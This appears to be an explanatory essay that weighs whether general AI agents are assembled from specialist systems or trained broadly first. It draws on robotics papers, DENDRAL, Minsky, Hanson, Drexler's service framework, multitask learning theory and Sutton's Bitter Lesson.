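# Whether general AI agents are assembled from specialists or trained as generalists first

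## What counts as a specialist, a generalist and coming first

A general-purpose agent is an AI system that can carry out many kinds of task, such as answering questions, playing games, operating a computer or moving a robot arm. Researchers disagree about how such agents come about. Some expect developers to build them gradually by combining systems that have each mastered a single skill. Others expect a broadly trained system to come first, with specialists made from it afterwards. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "specialist", "generalist" and above all "first" in more than one sense.

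### One robot, two ways to build it

Suppose a company wants a household robot that fetches things, folds laundry and washes dishes. It could train three separate controllers, one per chore, and add a small program that chooses which one runs at any moment (researchers call this choice "routing"). Or it could train one network on a wide range of household tasks and tell it in words which one to do. *SOP* (2026), a paper by researchers at the robot maker AgiBot, describes a similar robot that has to fold laundry, organise shelves and assemble furniture, each as reliably as a dedicated appliance would.

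Each controller in either design is a policy, meaning the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does. The usual notation is π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, define a generalist by adding one input, the task c, which gives π(a|s,c). In practice c is an instruction in a particular setting, for example "pick up the fork" in a given kitchen. They score the policy by the reward it can expect on average over tasks drawn from some distribution ρ:

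J(π; ρ) = average over tasks c drawn from ρ of V(c),

where V(c) is the expected total reward on task c, with later rewards counting for less. In these terms a specialist is a policy that training has fitted to a ρ with all its weight on one task or one narrow family of tasks. A generalist is a single policy, with one set of weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), fitted to a ρ that covers many different kinds.

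"Specialist" and "generalist" mean little until someone specifies which tasks are being considered. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define narrow AI as a system for one task or a few very similar ones, but "very similar" is open to interpretation. Korniak and colleagues train on up to 144 tasks, but all of them consist of grasping and lifting an object, so for the household robot they would all count as fetching. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a model from the appliance maker Midea, folds several kinds of household item. It is a generalist compared with a controller that folds only towels, but a specialist compared with a robot that also does the dishes.

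DeMaVLA was also built in two stages, as most such systems now are. In pretraining, the broad first stage, the network learned from about 5,000 hours of recordings of two-armed robots at work. In post-training, which sharpens particular skills, it learned from folding data, including corrections that people made when the robot failed. DeMaVLA is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Pretraining for a VLA usually starts with a network that has already learned from images and text.

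Post-training often works by imitation, as in the folding data. The main alternative is reinforcement learning (RL), which trains by trial and error using a reward. The robot tries to fold a shirt, a reward signal marks the attempt as a success or a failure, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to success more likely. RL can therefore find movements that no human demonstrated, but it needs a great many attempts.

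A company that had started with three controllers could still end up with one network. It could run the controllers, record what they do, and train a new network to reproduce it, which is called distillation. The controllers are the teachers and the new network is the student, and training reduces some measure of the difference between their outputs. Another method, weight merging, combines the trained networks by arithmetic on their weights. *UniDex-ViTac* (2026) used distillation for a robot hand. It trained ten specialists by RL, each to handle one object, and then trained one generalist on their successful attempts.

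Training one network on several tasks can produce transfer, where learning one task improves performance on another, or interference, where it makes performance on another worse. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025) describes transfer in a single policy trained to get fallen humanoid robots of different builds back on their feet. The policy worked on a robot called NUGUS, where a specialist trained only for that body had failed. Korniak and colleagues saw interference when they tuned a broad robot policy on one picking task and it got worse at picking up objects outside that task.

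### A general method is not a generalist

One training procedure can often produce good policies for many tasks. If the company runs the same RL code three times, once per chore, it gets three networks with separate weights, so more practice at folding doesn't change how the robot washes. We call such a procedure a general method, even though each network it produces is a specialist. The best-known example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm and a separate network for each game.

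In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) explicitly distinguish using one architecture for many tasks from using one trained network for them. They note that reinforcement learning researchers had mostly kept the same architecture and settings across tasks but learned different parameters for each one. Their own system, Gato, used one network with the same weights for 604 tasks, including Atari games, image captioning and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. One way to tell the two cases apart is to see whether a network trained for one task can be given another, as Gato could, whereas AlphaZero's chess network cannot even take a Go position as input.

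The same result can seem to support either side if readers confuse a broad training procedure with a broad network. Ten good specialists produced by one procedure show that the procedure is broad, but not that any network has broad ability or that the ten could be combined into one.

### Three meanings of "first"

"Coming first" most plainly means existing earlier. In robotics and game playing, specialists mostly did come first, though the record is not clear-cut. Reed and colleagues list several early generalists, including a 2017 network that Kaiser and colleagues trained jointly on eight speech, image and text tasks. Historical order is also weak evidence of a necessary order. Specialists may have come earlier because generalists need them as ingredients, or only because they were easier to build with the computers of the time.

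Whether specialists or generalists come earlier in the training of a single system is a separate question. Gato learned its control skills from recordings of specialist RL agents, so for those skills the specialists came first. *FIERCE* (2026) starts with a generalist robot policy and uses its behaviour to begin training a small, fast specialist, which then improves through its own practice and runs without the generalist. The paper aims for a better trade-off between performance and computation, and does not assume that the smaller policy is inherently more capable.

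Some systems combine generalist and specialist training. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a household generalist from the company Physical Intelligence that can fold laundry and operate an espresso machine. Its training began from a general vision-language model, then used robot data that included recordings made by more specialised agents, which had already been through RL post-training. The data also included failures and ordinary human demonstrations, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes so that the network could distinguish good recordings from bad ones.

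The last meaning concerns whether general ability first appears in one system or in a group. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) take seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They define AGI as the capacity to perform any task that humans routinely perform, and they cite Eric Drexler's 2019 model of many task-bounded AI services as a precedent. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. One hands out the work and later writes up the result, another finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs the analysis in code.

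Tomašev and colleagues also point out that the members of such a group may be copies of a single base model. General ability could then first appear in the group even though each member began as a broadly trained network. The table covers three cases. The last is a variant of the household robot in which the company tunes all three controllers from one pretrained model.

| Case | Earlier in history | Earlier in training | Where the broad ability appears |
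|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | Specialist-first: single-task agents already existed | Specialist-first for control tasks: it learned from their recordings | In one network |
| π0.7 making espresso | Specialist-first: RL-tuned models were already doing it | Generalist-first: training began from a vision-language model | In one network |
| Household robot with three tuned controllers | Specialist-first: single-skill controllers are the older design | Generalist-first: all three come from one pretrained model | In the group |

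The last column depends on what success rate counts as having an ability, so anyone who says where an ability "first" appears has to state that threshold. The base model in Korniak and colleagues' experiments, an earlier Physical Intelligence VLA called π0.5, succeeded on about 30% of attempts at the selected picking tasks before any further training. With a pass mark of 25%, it already had the ability on average and the later specialists only improved it, but with a pass mark of 90% it did not.

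### What a fair comparison needs

Answering the historical question requires dates, but answering the training question requires experiments that compare the two orders on the same tasks, with the same data, computation and information. Such experiments are harder to arrange than they sound.

*UniDex-ViTac* compares a generalist distilled from ten single-object specialists with a network trained by RL on all ten objects together. The RL budgets match, since each specialist trained for 1,000 updates and the joint network trained for 10,000. The distilled generalist succeeded on 68.3% of attempts and the joint network on 56.0%. But only the generalist had an extra round of training, through distillation, and its score comes from a separate final evaluation, while the joint network's was measured at the end of training. The specialists outperformed the distilled generalist by an average of 26.0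 percentage points. This gap is harder still to interpret, because the specialists had information about the scene that a deployed robot would lack, as well as human movements to refer to, while the generalist had only realistic sensor inputs. The 26 points therefore combine the effects of handling more objects and having less information.

*Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* comes closer to isolating how much performance is lost by training one policy for many robots. It compares a shared policy with ten separately trained specialists for each robot, using the same training settings and reward, with 100 test attempts per policy. The shared policy succeeded more than 58% of the time on every robot, even when that robot was left out of its training, and the paper describes the overall loss relative to the specialists as modest. The comparison covers different robot bodies but only one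 task.

If three specialists get a thousand hours of practice each, "the same computation" could mean one thousand hours for the generalist or three thousand. Reed and colleagues trained a second network of Gato's size and design only on 51 Atari games. It beat the average human on 44 of them, while Gato, which drew less than a fifth of its training samples from Atari, did so on 23. The comparison cannot establish whether the other tasks interfered, Gato had too little practice on each game, or it had too little capacity for each. Reed and colleagues lean towards capacity and suggest that a larger Gato might do better.

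Korniak and colleagues fixed the total amount of robot experience instead. One joint run over 16 tasks took 2.9 times fewer gradient steps (individual adjustments of the weights) than 16 separate runs to reach about the same improvement, though single-task experts stayed slightly ahead on the tasks they had trained for. The experiment was done entirely in simulation. Every model started from π0.5, so the experiment compares two ways of further training a generalist and doesn't test a specialist that never had broad pretraining.

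*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from Toyota Research Institute, compared single-task policies trained from scratch with policies first trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks. The people running the real-world trials did not know which policy was in control, the order was random, and each policy faced the same starting arrangement of objects. Each policy got 50 attempts per real-world task and condition. Without further tuning, the broad model did about as well as the specialists in simulation and worse in some of the real-world conditions. After tuning on the same task demonstrations that the specialists had used, it outperformed them when the team pooled the tasks.

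The two sides had equal task data, but only one also had the 1,700 hours of pretraining data. Whether that is unfair depends on how many tasks will eventually use the same pretraining. The winner was a specialist made by tuning a generalist on one task, so the experiment bears on what to train first and much less on what kind of system to deploy. Scores can also shift with batch size, the mix of data and which parts of a network are tuned, according to *RoboCasa365* (2026), which tests robot models across 300 simulated training tasks.

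Matched tests on familiar tasks don't measure competence at something new, which is what people most want from a general agent. To measure that, the test tasks should come from a different ρ than the training tasks. Korniak and colleagues found that policies tuned on a single task gained little in new scenes and got worse on new objects. Policies tuned on many tasks beat the untuned model by up to 58 points in new scenes and up to 39 points on new objects, provided the method included a second network that learned to estimate the value of actions. On the LIBERO benchmark, whose tasks differ far more from one another, they saw forgetting and no comparable gain.

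"New" also needs a definition, because studies use different kinds of new task, and only some test what a system can do without help. For Korniak and colleagues, it means lifting a knife after practice with ladles and pots. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task outside its training, while a person coached it step by step in words. Reed and colleagues held four tasks out of Gato's training, then tuned it on a limited number of demonstrations of each. On one of them, the Atari game boxing, a network with no pretraining seemed to do better.

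The specialist-first order would gain support if a system distilled or assembled from specialists beat a jointly trained network on the same tasks, using the same total resources, and also handled tasks that none of its specialists had been trained on. The generalist-first order would gain support if specialists made from a broad model beat specialists trained from scratch, even after counting the resources used for pretraining, and if broad models could handle new tasks that collections of specialists could not.

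Tomašev and colleagues propose identifying general ability in groups by looking for networks of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive domains. That test also needs a control in which the best single member works alone, with the group's tools and as much computing power as the whole group. Otherwise, a group might do better only because it uses more computing power.

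## The argument that general ability accumulates from specialist skills

A company with working controllers for fetching, folding and dishwashing can add a fourth for vacuuming, then a fifth, and might expect to end up with a general household robot. Researchers have defended some form of this expectation since the 1960s, although the parts they had in mind changed from rules about chemistry to software services and trained networks. The argument has four premises:

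1. Useful work divides into tasks.
2. Developers can build a specialist for each task, or each narrow family of tasks, one at a time.
3. They can reuse these parts and combine them to do things that no single part does.
4. A large enough collection, combined in this way, covers everything a general agent could do.

If all four hold, nobody needs to build a generalist directly, because general ability grows along with the collection.

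The argument only works if skills can be reused and combined, because there are too many chores to train a specialist for each. Suppose a robot has 20 skills, such as opening a drawer or wiping a surface, and a chore uses three different skills in order. That gives 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible sequences. Most would be pointless, but if even one in ten is a real chore, a company would need to train 684 separate specialists instead of 20 skills that combine. A twenty-first skill would add another 1,140 sequences. If each chore used five skills, the original 20 would give 1,860,480 sequences.

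The count doesn't reflect the difficulty of combining skills. Each skill has to leave the room in a state where the next can start, and with 20 skills there are 380 ordered pairs where this can fail. Errors also build up. If every skill works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a chore of three steps succeeds 86% of the time and a chore of ten steps only 60%. Something also has to choose the sequence of skills, which may be the hardest part of an unfamiliar chore.

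### Domain knowledge against general methods

The early case for specialists grew out of disappointment with a general method. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that compared its current situation with its goal, found a difference and looked for an operation that would reduce it. The same procedure could handle logic proofs and puzzles once someone had translated them into its format. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg pointed out in *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971) that this translation was often difficult and that the general procedure was weak on hard problems.

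Their evidence came from DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules. Its main input was a mass spectrum, which a chemist obtains by breaking up a sample with an electron beam and recording the masses of the fragments. One part of the program generated every chemically plausible structure, and another predicted the spectrum each would produce. Together they could in principle handle any molecule in their domain, but they were slow and the first part generated far too many candidates. The team then added rules specific to particular chemical families. They estimated that the rules for amines made the program up to 30,000 times faster.

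One amine with 20 carbon atoms has 14,715,813 possible structures. The specialised rules cut these to 1,284,792 using the mass spectrum alone, and to one when a second instrument supplied the number of methyl groups (a carbon atom with three hydrogens). Feigenbaum and colleagues acknowledged that much of this last reduction came from the extra measurement. Still, the program needed rules about amines to use that measurement so quickly, and a typical amine problem took half a second.

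Feigenbaum concluded that a program's power comes mainly from what it knows about its domain, and much less from its general reasoning method. He and his colleagues published this "knowledge is power" generalisation for the first time, according to his note in Stanford's library catalogue. It became the founding principle of expert systems, programs that apply a large body of knowledge to one field. These systems did well within their fields but did not broaden much. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, attributed the systems' success largely to narrow focus and found them generally less flexible than human experts.

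One could build general ability by connecting many expert systems to what researchers called a "big switch", which selects the right specialist whenever the problem changes. Feigenbaum and colleagues discussed this idea but built something different in DENDRAL, whose switch fell back on a slow general procedure when no specialist fitted. They also wrote a program that derived new specialists for thiols, thioethers, ethers, alcohols and amines from the general theory of mass spectrometry. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) later described the strategy, in *DENDRAL*, as seeking generality by automating the acquisition of specialised knowledge. DENDRAL is therefore good evidence that specialists outperform general methods on hard problems, but much weaker evidence that they come first, since a general theory produced several of them.

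### Minds and machines made of many parts

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, made a psychological version of the argument in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent alone. His running example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder only controls when to start, add a block and stop. Other agents find each block, pick it up and put it down, and these rely on agents for seeing and grasping. Around the same time, the roboticist Rodney Brooks was building robots from layers of simple behaviours.

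Minsky did not think that adding more agents was enough. He adopted his colleague Seymour Papert's idea that some of the most important steps in a child's development come from new ways of managing skills the child already has. For the household robot, this would mean improving the part that chooses the order in which the robot uses its 20 skills, without changing the skills themselves. The book presents a theory and sketches many possible mechanisms, but Minsky never built a complete system to test it.

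The economist Robin Hanson made a related case in 2008, in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thought that a single AI system might improve itself abruptly. Hanson defended Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat had begun in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Lenat had earlier built EURISKO, a program that discovered its own rules of thumb, and had concluded that AI systems learned slowly because they contained so little knowledge. Hanson found this plausible. On this view, lack of knowledge is the main limit on AI, and researchers would do better to build a large shared store of it than to start each project from scratch with a cleverer design.

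Hanson later put more weight on the number of parts. According to conversation notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016), he suggested that the brain contains many different modules and that the more modules a system has, the less it gains from improving any one. If 100 modules contributed equally and independently, for example, doubling the contribution of one would raise the total by 1%. The research group AI Impacts recorded a similar view from him, that intelligence depends on having many tools, none of them fully general.

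Hanson was wrong about where the content would come from. He expected AI systems to be able to use Cyc's curated database well before they could use ordinary human writing, but language models learned mostly from ordinary writing. He was closer to right about how much content would matter. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later blog post that scores the predictions both men made in the debate, puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. One commenter on the post favours Hanson on the importance of human-made content but Yudkowsky on reuse, because developers mostly retrained their systems and threw the old ones away.

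If that is right, knowledge has accumulated in the data, with very little in the modules. Developers now often reuse trained networks, as when Korniak and colleagues tuned π0.5 for picking tasks. But π0.5 is one broad model, and Hanson's account depends on many narrower parts that stay in use after the projects that made them end. He and Yudkowsky resumed the dispute in 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games.

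### How Drexler's services are meant to fill the gaps

DENDRAL's developers had automated the making of specialists for five families of molecule. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, extended the idea to every kind of task and called the result Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program, such as translating a document or steering a car.

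Any fixed set of services, however large, leaves gaps. Drexler answers this objection by defining general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so a general system does not need every skill in advance. He then separates learning from performing. People learn and act with the same brain, but a developer can train a network on one set of machines, freeze it and distribute copies that learn nothing more. Other programs can therefore supply learning as a separate service.

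Developing a service is also a series of tasks: working out what the client wants, choosing a design, training the system, testing it, deploying it and correcting it when users complain. Drexler assumes that AI will gradually automate human tasks in general, so it will gradually automate these too. He could already point to programs that searched for better network designs. People might continue to take part for a long time, with their work shifting from technical details to describing the task and judging the results.

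Drexler explains how requests reach the right service by picturing all possible tasks as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of that space, like a tile on a floor. Software could represent the request and every available service as lists of numbers, then pick the service whose numbers are closest to the request's. An existing service would cover a request to find faces in a photograph, but there might be none for spotting a rare disease in cassava plants.

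The request would then go to a second layer of services that train new ones. One of them might find a similar existing service, perhaps a network that recognises diseases in other crops, and tune it on pictures of sick cassava. The first client has to wait and pay for the data and computation, but later clients can use the new service at once. If none of the training services can produce what is needed, the request passes to AI research systems that search more widely for new designs, training algorithms and data. Drexler expects even these to work mainly by delegating parts of the job to narrower services.

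On this account, general ability belongs to the whole pool of specialists, and no single member needs to have it. Drexler makes the claim in one line of his workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019): "Automated service development is general intelligence".

However, the services that build other services have a very broad job. To produce a competent specialist for any request, they must together interpret requests from every field, recognise a good result and detect when the specialist they built fails. Drexler divides this work among narrower components, but he does not demonstrate that the division works for tasks far from any existing service. If one of these components has to be a generalist, CAIS still needs a generalist to build its specialists.

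Drexler's specialists can also have broad knowledge. He uses translation as an example of a bounded service, but says that a translator would benefit from training on an unlimited range of text and from deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry. Such a translator would specialize in one task but have learned almost as broadly as a generalist. CAIS is therefore compatible with developers starting with broad training when they build each service. Drexler mainly disputes the idea that people need to deploy a single, self-improving general agent.

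He also pointed out that networks can divide labour by themselves. In a 2017 translation system with thousands of small "expert" networks, one component sent each sentence fragment to a few of them, and during training the experts came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning. The developers trained all of them together as one system, though, so the example doesn't show how well separately trained specialists would combine.

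In 2019 Drexler thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating French. He also found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. Language models have since made this much easier to imagine. His point about designs has held up better, because a network like Gato can do many tasks without being the best available system for each.

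### Whether trained models can combine skills

CAIS and the count of 6,840 sequences both depend on the assumption that a system with two skills can learn to use them together. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on a language model in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote functions that alter strings of text and gave them meaningless names, so that the model could not guess what a function did from its name. The model first learned each function separately. The researchers then hid the definitions and asked for compositions, such as f applied to g's output.

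The model learned to compose functions through reinforcement learning on compositions of two functions, but not through further practice on single functions. It could then handle pairs it had not practised and some chains of more than two. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same kind of problem did not produce these gains. The ability to compose also carried over to an arithmetic puzzle on which the model had practised no compositions, provided it had already learned the puzzle's basic skills.

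These results support the premise that parts can combine, but composing them is itself a skill. The model did not acquire it just by learning the parts, though once it had been rewarded for composing in one domain, it could do so in another. Minsky drew a similar lesson from Papert. A company that trained 20 household skills separately might therefore also need to train on combinations, though perhaps on only a small fraction of the 6,840.

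The experiment tests the premise under easier conditions than a physical task would. Any string that one function produces is a valid input for the next, whereas a robot that puts a cup down on its side can't then pour into it. All the skills were also in one network, which had been trained on an enormous amount of text before it learned any of the functions. The result shows that a broadly trained model can learn to combine narrow skills, but a specialist-first account is right only if separately trained specialists can be combined too.

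### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that even if skills combine and robots do more chores every year, this would not show progress towards general intelligence. They called the mistake of treating an early success as the first step on a continuous path, without showing that the path continues, the first-step fallacy. Stuart Dreyfus compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

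The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell restated the objection in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of the four fallacies she describes is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue and IBM's quiz-playing Watson as first steps toward general intelligence, but neither led to a general system. Like the Dreyfus brothers, she thinks common sense is the unexpected obstacle.

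In terms of the four premises, the objection is that a collection of skills can keep growing without ever covering what a general agent covers. For example, the household robot might find the family hamster on a kitchen counter it is clearing. Any of its 6,840 skill combinations could go badly if it mistakes the hamster for rubbish. Adding a hamster skill would deal with this case but not with the next unexpected thing on the counter.

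Lenat and Hanson would reply that common sense is more content that the collection should include. Cyc was the most determined attempt to add it by hand, and after four decades it had not produced a general agent. This is strong evidence against writing common sense down one statement at a time, but weaker evidence against accumulating learned skills, since a network can pick up regularities that nobody thought to write down.

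Drexler would reply that when existing skills don't cover a task, the client can request a new service. This works when the client knows that the task is new, as with the cassava disease. It works less well for the hamster, because the robot has to realise that its skills don't cover the situation before it can ask for help, and it may treat the hamster as another small object on a counter.

The objection shows that success at narrow tasks is poor evidence of a continuous path to general ability, but it doesn't show that no such path exists. Composition experiments make the dispute easier to test, because researchers can add skills one at a time and measure whether performance improves on tasks that none of those skills was trained for. If performance on those tasks doesn't improve as skills are added, the Dreyfus brothers have the stronger argument.

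### An archipelago of experts

Daniel Kilov of the Australian National University offers a more radical reply, that human intelligence is also a collection of narrow skills. He is responding to a 2025 paper by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Mitchell, who distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. A language model gains a capability when, for instance, its accuracy at three-digit addition jumps from 1% to 80% as it grows from 6 billion to 175 billion parameters. Intelligence, in their sense, means solving many different problems with a few compact ideas, as physicists do when they apply the inverse square law to gravity, electric charge and sound. They don't regard a vast assembly of separate calculators as a substitute for that.

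Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that by this standard most human thinking would not count as intelligent. He cites studies in which expertise does not transfer even to similar tasks. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Wally in a crowded picture. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are arranged at random. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices when researchers changed the rules, and experienced accountants had more trouble applying a new tax law. Kilov concludes that experts seem flexible because they have met so many variations before. If people with such brittle skills count as intelligent, he argues, so should an "archipelago of experts", an artificial system made of millions of specialised modules with few connections between them.

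One of Kilov's main examples supports his argument less than it seems to. In a 1980 experiment, people were asked how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. They had earlier read about a general who split his army to converge on a fortress by several mined roads. In one version, only 3 of 15 people found the matching solution, which was to send weak rays from several directions. In another, the researchers told people to use the story, and everyone solved the problem. The hint contained no medical knowledge, so people could already apply the analogy and had only failed to notice that it was relevant. A later study of mathematical analogies supports Kilov better, because only 50% to 68% of people succeeded even after learning which numbers matched.

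Kilov's experts also had a long general education before they specialised. A radiologist could talk, read and cross a road years before she saw her first X-ray, and she still can. The studies show that expert skill is narrow once people have it, but they don't show whether anyone could acquire it without first having general abilities. Kilov's other example of an archipelago, current language models, raises the same problem, because developers train each model's many specialised patterns together in one network.

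The archipelago also loses much of what made accumulation look practical. Twenty skills cover thousands of chores only if the robot can pass work from one to another, and Kilov's islands share no representations and are only weakly connected. Twenty isolated experts cover just 20 kinds of task, so the archipelago would need many more experts to cover the same range.

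## The argument that broad training must come first

Kilov's radiologist had a general education before she specialised, and people who expect generalists to come first think that machines need one too. They point out that tasks share structure. A household robot has to recognise objects, judge distances and control its grip whether it is folding a shirt or loading a dishwasher. A network that trains on many tasks can learn these shared skills once, and should then need only a little training for each new task.

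The usual argument is that broad training should teach the same skills with less data than specialist training. Some researchers also make the stronger claim that a system may never learn certain skills if it practises only those skills.

### What sharing saves

Suppose, for illustration, that the shared part takes 100,000 training examples to learn and each skill takes 1,000 more. Training fifty specialists from scratch takes 50 × 101,000 = 5,050,000 examples. Training one network that learns the shared part once and then all fifty skills takes 100,000 + 50 × 1,000 = 150,000, about one thirty-fourth as many. A fifty-first skill would take another 101,000 examples with a new specialist, or 1,000 with the shared network.

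The saving depends on how much the tasks have in common. If the shared part took only 100 examples, 50 skills would take 55,000 examples to train separately and 50,100 to train together, which is hardly worth the trouble. With a single skill, there is no saving.

The example also doesn't show which kind of training has to come first. A company could train a laundry-folding specialist on 101,000 examples, copy it 49 times and retrain each copy on a different chore with 1,000 examples, again using 150,000 in total. But this only works if folding teaches everything in the shared part, including whatever dishwashing and vacuuming need. The case for broad training first therefore depends on whether one narrow task can teach the structure that other tasks will use.

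### A bound for shared representations

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, worked out how much sharing a representation across tasks can help in a general mathematical setting. There are T tasks, with n labelled examples of each. A shared representation h turns the raw input into K numbers, called features, and a small task-specific function f turns the features into an answer. The learner chooses h and all T task-specific functions together to minimise the average error on the nT training examples.

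Their first theorem limits how far the result can fall short of the best possible choice. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E − E* ≤ c₁LG/(nT) + c₂QS/(n√T) + √(8 ln(4/δ)/(nT)).

On the left, E is the average error on fresh data across the T tasks, and E* is the lowest average error that any h and f from the same families could achieve. The three terms on the right account for the error added by learning the representation, by learning the task-specific parts, and by requiring confidence in the result. c₁ and c₂ are constants.

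In the first term, L is the limit on how sharply the answer can change when the features change. G measures the flexibility of the family of representations by how closely its members can match random noise on the observed inputs. A more flexible family needs more data before a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. For many common families G grows like √(nT), so the term shrinks like 1/√(nT). Every example from every task reduces it, so with enough tasks the term is close to zero even if each task has few examples.

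Q measures the flexibility of the task-specific parts in a similar way, and S is the largest overall size that the features can take on the training data. This second term typically shrinks like 1/√n as the number of examples per task, n, grows, but adding tasks doesn't reduce it. The last term depends on δ, the chance that the guarantee fails, and is usually small.

A second theorem covers new tasks, which matter more for a general agent. The learner keeps the representation and fits only a new f to n examples of a task it has never seen. If old and new tasks come from the same distribution (ρ in the household robot example), the error due to the representation shrinks like 1/√T. Quadrupling the number of training tasks therefore halves this error, but quadrupling the practice on each task doesn't change it. This is the formal reason to doubt the copying plan, which tries to learn the shared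 representation from a single task (T = 1).

Maurer and colleagues also show how much joint training can help when a few simple features are enough. If the inputs have d dimensions and only K features matter, then with very many tasks the error bound falls to √(K/d) times the standard bound for learning each task alone. With d = 1,000 and K = 10, that is a tenth. Because the bound shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of examples per task, learning each task alone would take a hundred times as many examples to reach the same bound. They conclude that joint training isn't worth the extra computation if K is close to d.

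In the same setting, a learner trained on only one task can do badly. Suppose each task is to sort points in 1,000 dimensions into two classes, and the learner sees 100 examples of one task without knowing which directions matter. A formula in the paper implies that, with 95% probability, the learner will misclassify at least 28% of new points, compared with half for guessing.

However, the guarantee for joint training needs many tasks. In this sorting problem, according to Maurer and colleagues, a number much greater than K²d is sufficient, which for K = 10 and d = 1,000 means much greater than 100,000. Fewer tasks may work in practice, since this condition may not be necessary. Still, 50 chores are far too few to meet it, while the text of the internet might plausibly contain enough tasks. The bound also compares the learner only with the best *shared* representation. If the tasks have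 little in common, even that representation may serve them poorly, and the result is interference.

### Skills that narrow data could not teach

The copying plan would fail even sooner if the first specialist could not learn its own skill. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) constructed an artificial task in which this happens. Each input contains 64 random bits and four switches, and each switch stands for a different group of four bits. If only one switch is on, the network has to report whether that switch's group contains an odd number of ones. If all four are on, it has to report the same for the 16 bits in the four groups combined.

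Forty networks were trained only on the 16-bit problem, and none learned it after two billion examples. Another forty were trained on the 16-bit problem and the four small ones in equal proportion. Of these, 27 learned the 16-bit problem, typically within 200 million examples, although it made up only a fifth of their training.

A likely explanation is that the first layer computes the four small answers and the next layer combines them, so the network never has to process all 16 bits at once. Networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly and less often (19 of 40). But even they did better with broad data than with narrow data, so combining earlier answers can't be the whole explanation.

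The result supports broad training, because practice on other tasks made a narrow skill learnable. It also fits the accumulation argument rather well, because the networks mastered the four small problems before the combination, and the "broad" data contained exactly the parts that the target skill needed. None of the data was as unrelated to that skill as Roman history is to coding. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and don't know how often real tasks behave this way. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text.

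They also compared ways of making a small specialist in predicting Python code when a broad model already exists. They trained some networks from scratch and distilled others from a general model with 8 billion parameters (weights). To make a third group, they pruned a general model with 1 billion parameters, deleting parts of it and retraining the rest on Python. Pruning needed much less data than the other two methods to reach the same prediction error at the same size. They describe this result as tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each size. The comparison also leaves out the data used to train the general model.

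Deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The model's Python skill was evidently not in a separate block that someone could extract. This makes a language model a doubtful example of Kilov's archipelago, though its skills might still be distinct in a way this method doesn't detect.

### One expensive model, many uses

The economic case for training one large model rests mainly on how little extra training it takes to turn an existing model into a specialist. Pretraining is done once, however many specialists are made from it. In the example with 50 skills, the 100,000 shared examples come to 2,000 per skill, and the 1,000 examples specific to each skill bring the total to 3,000. A rival that trains one specialist from scratch needs 101,000. Any improvement to the shared part also benefits all 50 skills, so a developer with a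 limited budget for computation has good reason to spend most of it on that part.

Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent systems in any domain are now general ones, and that most models sold for a single field are tuned general models. But they also note that a coding assistant carries a lot of knowledge about history and cookery that it never uses, and that a larger network costs more to run. The cheapest system to train may therefore not be the cheapest to run. A laundry service, for example, might do best to start from a broad model and deploy a small one, as *FIERCE* did with its robot policies.

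### Computation against built-in knowledge

This kind of investment becomes more attractive as computation gets cheaper. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, focuses on this trend in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay that people on this side of the debate often cite. He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. In chess, massive search beat programs built on expert knowledge of the game. About 20 years later, search combined with learning from self-play did the same in Go. Speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course.

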